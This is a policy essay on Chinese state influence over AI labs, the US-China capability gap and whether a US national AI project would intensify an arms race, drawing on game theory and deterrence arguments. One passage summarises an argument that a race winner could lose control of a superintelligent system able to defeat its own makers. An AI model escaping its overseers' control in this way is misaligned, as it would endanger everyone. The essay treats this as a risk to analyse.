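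The measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so Moonshot can train and test a new model without asking permission. The measures set a condition on release, much like the approval that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require. However, Chinese officials mainly check for forbidden content, while the American debate is mostly about dangerous abilities.

### Plans and state customers

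China's national plans focus much more on using AI than on inventing it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy covers industry, science, consumer goods and public services, but does not assign any company to build the next frontier model.

According to The Cairo Review, the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, adds provisions for government purchases and leasing of compute, evaluation of models, and a national system to monitor computing power and send it where it is needed. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises has also pushed them to invest in compute and support open-source AI. This gives AI start-ups customers they would otherwise have struggled to win, such as state-owned power companies and railways.

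JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as deploying cheap, "good enough" models at scale, and America's as concentrating on the frontier. If that is right, the two governments are pursuing different goals, and a secret American project to build the most powerful model would be a response to a plan that Beijing has not published.

### Chips

Officials interfere most directly in the choice of chips. The government wants Chinese companies to stop depending on Nvidia, and in September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Other policies make compute cheaper. Since 2022 a national programme has steered new data centres towards western provinces with cheap power, and some cities give start-ups vouchers to rent computing time.

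DeepSeek's experience shows how such pressure can set a company back. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the finished model, which came out late. The policy could still work if it gives Huawei enough customers to improve its chips, but in the meantime AI companies bear part of the burden of building a Chinese chip industry.

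### State money and special shares

In 2025 China's central government set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. A separate chip industry fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024. City governments invest too, and in 2025 Zhipu took money from funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

Some small state shareholdings carry unusual rights that give the state more control than its ownership alone would. In 2021 an investor linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and is one of China's largest AI developers. Such shares are most common in companies that publish news and video, so they probably matter more for censorship than for AI research.

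### Party branches, passports and foreign buyers

Chinese company law requires firms to let members of the Communist Party organise at work, and the Party's rules call for a branch wherever there are three or more members. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular company's branch only holds study sessions or also passes on what officials want before anyone writes an order.

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, because they feared that the travelers would reveal secrets or that US authorities would detain them.

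Beijing also limits who can buy an AI company. In December 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, a start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the deal, reportedly barred two founders from leaving the country during the review, and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it, though the state did not take over Manus itself. Moving the head office abroad had not put the company beyond Beijing's reach, so some founders may now leave China earlier or never start a company there.

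### Whether steering helps

The best evidence concerns facial recognition software. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese companies that sold this software to the police. A police contract can give a company access to surveillance video that no private business could collect. The company trains its software on the video and can then build better products for shops or banks.

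Beraja and his colleagues compared contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras to contracts with forces that had few. This helped them separate the value of the data from the money and prestige that any government contract brings. The companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software. A companion study written with Andrew Kao, *AI-tocracy* (2023), found that companies produced about 49% more software in the two years after a government contract. Police forces bought more of the technology after local protests, and because the companies did not choose when people would protest, this helps show whether the contracts caused the increase.

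Both studies count new software products regardless of quality. The result is also hard to apply to language models, because the police have no monopoly on text as they do on street video. It might apply better to the factory and hospital data that AI Plus could open up. In these cases, the state helped as a customer that shared valuable data, without telling companies what to invent for other customers.

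Chinese governments also act as venture capitalists. Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Wenwei Peng counted about $184 billion in government venture investment in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023 (*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, 2024). Compared with private funds, the government funds:

- spread their money more widely across the country,
- chose firms with weaker track records,
- and saw those firms grow faster afterwards.

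Private investors often followed government investors. One explanation is that local officials knew about promising companies that investors in Beijing and Shanghai had overlooked. But a firm with a government investor may also get permits and contracts more easily, and firms that start small can grow quickly in percentage terms. The study cannot fully separate the effect of choosing good firms from the effect of favourable treatment.

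Strong companies seem less keen on state money. In *Investing with the Government*, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu (2024) ran an experiment with Chinese venture capital and private equity firms. They showed managers profiles of invented investors with randomly varied government ties, and promised to match the managers with real investors like those they preferred. The average private firm disliked government investors, and the best performers disliked them most. The main reason was political interference in decisions. Together, these studies suggest that Chinese steering helps firms most when they lack capital, data or customers. They give little reason to think that more steering would help DeepSeek, whose founder paid for its research with profits from his hedge fund.

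### Links with the military

Sources disagree about how closely Chinese AI companies work with the armed forces. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that the AI labs have been deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex, and contrasts them with Anthropic, which placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. American officials, however, have accused two of the companies of helping the Chinese military. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernise it, which Zhipu denied doing. Later that year a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence operations.

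The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University examined 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Its report, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found that 338 organisations had won at least two contracts each, and that nearly three-quarters of these organisations were outside the traditional state defence industry. Private firms do military work in China, but most of these suppliers are not frontier developers.

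Because DeepSeek's model has open weights, a Chinese army unit can download and use it without the company's help or knowledge. A purchase notice that mentions DeepSeek therefore does not show that the company cooperated. A company that refused to cooperate would have less legal protection in China than in the United States. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine Moonshot suing the defence ministry over a contract clause and winning in even one court.

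### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by two to ten months, depending on who measures and how. Evaluators usually take a new Chinese or open-weight model, find the first American model that scored as well, and count the time between them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Even on this one index, the lag depends on which date is used for K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It was only 52 days on 23 October, when customers could already use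 K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

Epoch AI averages over longer periods and uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and separates private ones from those with public questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives estimates for offensive cyber tasks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

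| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight and proprietary models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
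| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–7 months |

The smaller numbers may be misleading because developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident. Results on private benchmarks suggest that open-weight models are weaker on unfamiliar work than their headline scores imply. Open-weight models and Chinese models are also not quite the same group. Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, about three months further back than Kimi. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

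In July, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *China has all but caught up* that Kimi K3 was largely on a par with the best American models. That was roughly fair for general benchmarks, where Raschka puts K3 only 95 days behind at launch. But K3 was far behind in the British and American governments' cyber tests, scoring 32.2% overall against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

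K3.1 Pro has since closed much of that distance. In December, AISI found that it did about as well as Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi's weights came out five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held, so the models any hacker can download have become more dangerous at about the same pace as frontier models.

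### Why they are behind

Chip restrictions, lack of money and state interference could each explain the gap. Their effects are hard to separate because China itself restricts some chip purchases, and money is less useful to a company that is not allowed to buy what it wants.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies with much less compute than their rivals will probably struggle to keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. A company with a tenth of the compute can try to invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods, or train on the answers of their models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI doubts that the first two help much, since rich companies also have good researchers and can copy methods too. Distillation could cut the compute a company needs severalfold, but probably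 not tenfold.

Chinese companies get a lot out of few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 five months earlier, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 used roughly eleven times as much training compute, though Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot could draw on five more months of published research. Still, a company that officials were badly mismanaging would be unlikely to come so close with so little compute. In writing about Kimi K3, Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, described Moonshot as competing directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on "far, far fewer resources".

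Some of that efficiency may come from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that copying cannot be the whole explanation, because K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This argument is reasonable but not decisive. K3.1 Pro is K3 with additional training at the end, the stage where a rival's answers are most useful, and Moonshot could have collected those answers before the defences were tightened.

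Money also matters. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and later said it would spend more. By comparison, the five biggest American spenders expect to average up to $166 billion each in 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

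The clearest harm from state interference comes from the pressure to use Chinese chips, which worsens the shortage of compute. Registration delays some launches but does not affect research. On this evidence, the shortage of compute explains most of the gap, and Beijing's orders explain a smaller share. The shortage comes partly from American export controls and partly from Chinese companies having less to spend. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap may be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could reach nine months, and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

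### When Beijing might take over

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing avoids takeovers because they would damage companies it needs. A nationalised lab could lose its best researchers, spend its time reporting to officials and fall behind even with plenty of state compute. Consistent with this argument, official documents call for better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law on the private economy also promises private firms a lasting place in the system.

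The argument is plausible, and the experiment by Colonnelli and his colleagues supports it, since the strongest private firms were the most reluctant to have the state as an investor. But Beijing has damaged successful industries before. In 2020 it stopped Ant Group, a finance company, from completing what would have been the largest flotation in history. The next year it banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. Chinese leaders know that heavy control harms the economy, but they have sometimes imposed it anyway.

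The Cairo Review lists five developments that might lead to harder measures:

- One company or model becomes indispensable and its managers resist official guidance.
- A model contributes to a serious cyber, biological or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- The United States crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
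- Companies escape control of their compute by using foreign data centres or foreign owners.

Beijing has already acted on something close to the last of these in the Manus case, without nationalising anything. The American threshold may matter most, because Chinese officials can read METR's public evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Even then, The Cairo Review expects tighter licences, compulsory government access and controlled allocation of chips before any formal seizure. Outsiders might not notice the change, because a company could keep its name, owners and website while officials decided what it trained.

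### How Chinese observers see Washington

According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts read the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes important enough. They also point to the Anthropic engineers at the NSA. A former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board and American executives' comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons give the same impression. The Cairo Review considers this reading incomplete, much like the American belief that Beijing has already effectively nationalised its labs. A Chinese official who knows about the eighteen-day shutdown of Fable 5 might reasonably doubt that American companies are freer than Chinese ones to release a model.

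She Zongming's commentary shows how American safety policy can look from China. He describes accusations of distillation as darts that Anthropic and its peers throw from the moral high ground, and mocks the American companies for calling for frontier AI to slow down while taking turns to release the strongest model. His article is about business rivalry, not military plans, but it suggests that even a sincere proposal to slow down would meet suspicion.

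### What China's record implies for the United States

China's example provides very little support for a merged national project. Its government has more power over companies than Washington does, yet it has left several of them competing at the frontier. If Beijing thought a single state lab was the fastest way to build advanced AI, it could have created one more easily than any American president could.

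China's record also complicates the case against state control. Chinese companies must register their chatbots, host Party branches and contend with official advice about chips, yet they are only a few months behind rivals that have far more compute. Requiring companies to test models before release evidently does not prevent rapid progress. This does not show that state direction caused the progress, since nobody can observe how Moonshot would have done with less direction.

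American officials could copy the parts of China's approach that make the state a better customer. They could share useful government data under proper safeguards and buy AI for ordinary public services without controlling research. They should avoid anything like China's pressure to use Huawei chips, which harmed companies' models by making the companies serve a second policy goal.

Some Chinese methods would not work in the United States. Beijing can keep researchers at home by limiting their travel because most of them are Chinese citizens with families there. Many of the leading researchers in America came from abroad and could have gone elsewhere. If Washington held their passports or told them where they could work, future researchers would have a good reason not to come.

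## How an arms race changes the argument

Chinese leaders would see an American national project coming and could respond by speeding up their own AI development, spying harder or merging the companies they have so far left to compete. Most plans for such a project assume that China's pace would stay the same.

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state takes measures for its own safety, a rival feels less safe and responds in kind, and both can end up in more danger although neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article became the standard account, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

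AI fits the second condition well. A model that finds flaws in American banks' software can find them in Chinese banks' software too. The National Security Agency defends American networks but, according to reports cited by The Cairo Review, also uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese ones. Beijing cannot check how the agency divides its work between the two tasks.

An arms race can begin without a national project. American companies warn that frontier models could enable catastrophic attacks, and some also argue that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. The Cairo Review argues that these two claims are a bad combination. If the models are that dangerous, Washington has a stronger case for denying China chips, and Beijing has a stronger case for treating American labs as part of a security project. Chinese officials may then see even an honest safety standard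 as a way to keep them out, and both governments become more involved with their own companies.

Some measures would alarm Beijing much more than others. Better protection for model weights threatens nobody, and testing models before release would, if anything, slow the United States down. A merged project that openly aimed to reach superintelligence first would be hard to see as defensive. But it might change Chinese policy less than expected, because many Chinese analysts already think Washington has final authority over the labs.

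### Whether a project would lengthen the lead

Suppose the United States is 24 months away from some capability, such as AI that can do AI research without human help, and China is 33 months away, which gives the United States a nine-month lead. If a national project pooled the companies' chips and made American progress 1.25 times as fast, the United States would reach the capability in 19.2 months. If China's pace stayed the same, the American lead would grow to 13.8 months.

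If China also speeds up by a factor of 1.25, it arrives in 26.4 months and the American lead falls to 7.2 months, which is less than the United States had without the project. Whenever both sides speed up by the same factor, the time between them shrinks by that factor. China could cancel the American gain with a smaller speed-up of about 17%, which would have it arrive in 28.2 months.

| Case | US arrives (months) | China arrives (months) | Lead (months) |
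|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| Project, no Chinese response | 19.2 | 33 | 13.8 |
| Project, China 17% faster | 19.2 | 28.2 | 9 |
| Project, China 25% faster | 19.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 |
| The same, with four months lost to reorganisation | 23.2 | 26.4 | 3.2 |
| No project, China 25% faster anyway | 24 | 26.4 | 2.4 |

The speeds are invented, but they show how easily a reorganisation could use up the gain. If merging the companies delayed the Americans by four months, they would be only 3.2 months ahead.

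The 7.2-month lead would contain as much progress as nine months did at the old pace, so American models would be just as far ahead in ability. But faster AI progress doesn't make hospitals patch their software or diplomats negotiate any faster, so the shorter lead would leave less time for everything that moves at human speed. The dangerous capability would also arrive sooner in both countries.

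It is hard to say whether China could manage 17%. Its companies are short of chips, and money alone won't quickly fix the shortage. But officials could move chips from other uses to one or two laboratories, stop pressing companies to train on Huawei hardware, or step up espionage. Forethought thinks China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States. It also warns that Beijing could try to slow the Americans down instead, for example by blockading Taiwan.

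If the project did lengthen the lead, the Americans could use some of it for safety. With a 13.8-month lead, they could stop for almost five months to test a dangerous system and still be nine months ahead. Forethought admits this is somewhat paradoxical, since speeding up now would make it easier to slow down later. But stopping would still be politically hard for a project founded to beat China.

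The original Manhattan Project supports that worry. Its scientists set out to beat Nazi Germany to the bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that the Germans were not close to building one. The work went on anyway, and Joseph Rotblat is usually remembered as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who believes the case for racing to superintelligence should be afraid to race. Their argument starts from two assumptions that the case itself needs: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care most about their own survival.

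One consequence is a greater risk of war. A decisive advantage would have to include the power to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike that it hoped would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

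- China has not noticed what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is nobody to race.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, buildings and people it would need.
- China thinks it may win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Good security would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to use force if it couldn't keep up by spying on the project.

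The other main danger is that the winner loses control of its own system. Rivals could copy a gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability. A sudden jump also leaves engineers the least time to check whether their control methods still work. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever directed such a system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign states, so a project meant to protect American democracy could end it.

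The argument about control is more convincing than the one about war. States have passed up several chances for a preventive attack in nuclear history. American officials discussed striking China's bomb programme in 1963 and 1964 but did not do it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the players who were behind regularly attacked the leader, but those players weren't risking real cities. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the first Chinese bomb did not threaten to disarm the United States, whereas the superintelligence in their argument would disarm its maker's rivals.

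The trap depends on the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If the advantage were gradual, China would have little reason to attack and engineers would have more time to keep control, but the main reason for a crash project would also disappear. Katzke and Futerman do not object to the United States trying to stay ahead in technology generally, which they treat as a separate policy from racing to superintelligence.

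### Two games

Racing could still be inevitable even if both countries would be better off without it. Whether it is depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose the outcomes have these values for the United States, and China's values mirror them:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 2 |

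This is a trust dilemma, in which the United States does better by matching China's choice. If China holds back, holding back is worth 4 to the United States and racing is worth 3. If China races, holding back is worth 0 and racing is worth 2. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. The United States does better on average by holding back if *p* is above two-thirds.

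Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2 on average, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. The United States and China should each race regardless of what they expect the other to do, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so more trust would not help.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side also restrains itself is above one in nine. They conclude that even very imperfect inspections could keep both sides from racing. This conclusion depends heavily on the high value they give to mutual restraint.

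Which of the two games a government is in depends on whether it would rather be the only one with superintelligence or have nobody build it. That preference depends largely on the risk of disaster. Suppose a controlled victory is worth 6, a disaster is worth nothing, and mutual restraint is still worth 4. If the chance of disaster is a quarter, racing alone is worth 4.5 and the government is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is a half, racing alone is worth 3 and the government is in a trust dilemma. The game changes when the chance of disaster is one-third, because racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint.

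Experts disagree about that risk by much more than this, so Washington and Beijing could easily think they are playing different games. Either one could start a race alone. If American leaders believe they can control superintelligence, they will race, and Chinese leaders who would have preferred restraint will have to follow.

In the first game, Beijing holds back only if it thinks there is a better than two-in-three chance that Washington will too. Launching a public national project to win the race would probably push Beijing's estimate well below that. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint requires something stronger than reassurance, such as sanctions or a credible threat that make racing alone worth less than 4.

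### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such a threat already exists. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the paper in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building a system that could dominate it. The threatened power would start by spying, then use cyberattacks to spoil the rival's training runs, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Because each side can do this to the other, neither can safely bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

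They therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. A huge secure site in the desert would be visible from space, and they expect it to provoke the attacks it was meant to withstand. They want Washington to make the threat of sabotage credible, keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, and build more chips at home.

Critics doubt that sabotage would deter anyone as reliably as nuclear weapons do. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made this case in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, and analysts at RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close the rival is. METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's research was accelerating, and a foreign intelligence service would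 need similar access to know when to act.

The effects of sabotage may also be short-lived. A company can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy or move it to another data centre, and weights stored elsewhere will survive the bombing of a building. An attack might therefore delay a project by only a few weeks while risking a war.

The threat of attack gives reasons both for and against state control. Merging the companies would leave an attacker fewer targets to find, and Katzke and Futerman also think centralisation would make the work more vulnerable to a single strike. But bombing a government laboratory is more obviously an act of war than corrupting a private company's training run, so an enemy might hesitate more. Washington could get some of that deterrence by declaring that it would treat an attack on a private AI data centre as an attack on the country.

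### How many racers, and what they know

A merger would also change the number of competitors. The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In the model, each team has a random level of ability and chooses how much care to take. Taking care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. If the winner took too little care, a disaster may ruin everyone.

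Let *s* be the winner's level of care, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster. Let *n* be the number of teams and *e* their hostility. Hostility is 1 if a rival's safe victory seems as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it seems as good as one's own. Finally, let *μ* be the range of possible abilities. Two results follow, with *s* never going above 1:

- If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, *s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*).
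- If every team knows everyone's ability and the winner leads the next team by *d*, *s* = *d* / *e*.

The second formula comes from the runner-up's choice. The runner-up will cut its own safety to catch the leader until winning carelessly is no better than losing to a careful rival. The leader can afford only as much care as keeps it ahead of that. If *μ* is 1, the average chance of disaster works out like this:

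| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows abilities | Everyone knows abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages don't apply to real AI, but the pattern is interesting. As one would expect, the race is more dangerous with more teams, because the top two are usually closer together. It is also more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows it is only just ahead has to cut corners, while one that knows it is far ahead doesn't have to.

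The first result helps the case for a merger, since fewer American competitors would mean less pressure to cut corners. But hostility between competitors matters as much as their number. In the table, two fully hostile teams are in about as much danger as five that are half as hostile. OpenAI would presumably rather see Anthropic build safe superintelligence than see the world end, while Washington and Beijing might each be less willing to accept the other's success. A merger that turned a commercial contest into one between two states could therefore increase hostility enough to cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors.

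The model also leaves out agreements. Its teams cannot promise to pause, inspect each other or punish cheating. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry if there is no agreement, but if both have agreed to pause, learning that the rival has stopped gives the team a reason to keep pausing too.

### If China races anyway

Supporters of a national project can reply that China will race whatever Washington does. If China speeds up by 25% either way, the United States would have a lead of 2.4 months without a project and 7.2 months with one. The project would then add 4.8 months to the lead, though a four-month reorganisation would reduce that gain to less than one month. The project's benefit therefore depends on how much of China's acceleration it would cause.

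Beijing wants to lead in AI, and the chip controls have already given it a reason to hurry. But there is no public sign of a Chinese crash programme to build superintelligence. A secret one is possible, but it would need so many scarce chips that other Chinese companies would probably notice the shortage, and American intelligence agencies would be looking for such a shortage.

Supporters also reply that one government can negotiate and keep an agreement more easily than several companies can. If the state ran all frontier research, a single order could stop it, and Chinese inspectors would have fewer places to visit. No domestic competitor could carry on while the others paused. The slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September has none of these guarantees.

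This is a good argument for giving the government the power to stop a training run, but the government can get that power without owning the companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants in many countries, including the United States and China. Governments signed the treaty and passed laws that bind the companies. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could bind AI companies in a similar way. A secret national project might be harder to inspect than a company, because military officials would be less willing to let inspectors in.

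AI is difficult to inspect, whoever owns it. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control mostly fails because monitoring reveals either too little to prove that a state is complying or so much that it endangers the state's security. Vaynman's work with Tristan Volpe suggests that agreements are most likely to succeed when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and the technology is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would not work.

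They are more hopeful about a treaty that covers only superintelligence, because they think a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI development. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because companies now train commercial models in the largest data centres and then use the same chips to serve customers. Satellite images can show a gigawatt data centre but not what its chips are computing. Inspectors would have to rely on methods such as outside audits, whistleblower reports and controls built into chips, which Katzke and Futerman also recommend.

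The United States has hardly begun to build the staff for this. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) puts the budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre, at just $10 million, less than a senior researcher can earn at a top lab. Funding inspectors would be useful whether or not the labs stayed private.

### Who gains from talk of a race

Talk of a race with China helps the American AI industry. According to the AI Now Institute, the industry's representatives have used it since the mid-2010s to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. More recently, it has helped companies get investment and subsidies. OpenAI has even presented wider freedom to train on copyrighted material as a matter of national security. AI Now argues that such talk makes a few firms seem too strategically important to fail. But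 it can also backfire. The same concern about China led to limits on Nvidia's and Oracle's exports.

Politicians use the argument too, as Trump did when he postponed his AI order in May. Ferguson reports that a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $125 million. The committee warns that AI rules would help China become superior.

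Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", because countries give up safety rules in the hope of winning. He thinks the sacrifice buys nothing:

- The lead does not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Removing rules does not reliably speed up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors.
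- Countries become less safe, because dangerous capabilities spread to everyone, including their enemies.

The first point is partly right. Chinese developers catch up with each American model within months, but by then the Americans usually have a better one, and a lead that companies keep renewing still has some value. For the second point, Abiri relies largely on studies of environmental regulation, and argues that emission standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Those standards gave car companies years to prepare, which AI companies would not have. The third point is the most persuasive. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a country that gives up its safety tests for speed may soon face dangers it did not test for.

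Companies that profit from the race can still be right about it, but their interest is a reason to check the evidence. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was well ahead, but the American build-up continued.

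People also use the race with China to justify opposite policies. Companies say that China will win unless Washington leaves them alone, while supporters of nationalisation say it will win unless Washington takes the companies over. The fact that the US is in a race does not show which policy would help.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, wants the two governments to call off the race by negotiating limits on AI, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He thinks this would also calm the competition between companies. The precedent is encouraging, but the first treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles took until 1972, when the two sides had become roughly equal. An American government that thinks it is ahead in AI has less reason to agree to stop.

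In early June, Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement, but the two governments have since at least begun to talk. They had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The first session took place in September, during a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

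Xi Jinping then visited Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides would hold another round of talks in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The White House statement calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version calls them an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

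Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American aims for the AI dialogue with China in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share methods of testing models and warn each other directly about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

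Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI. Their positions fit their interests, since the country that is behind has more to gain from a rule that slows everyone down.

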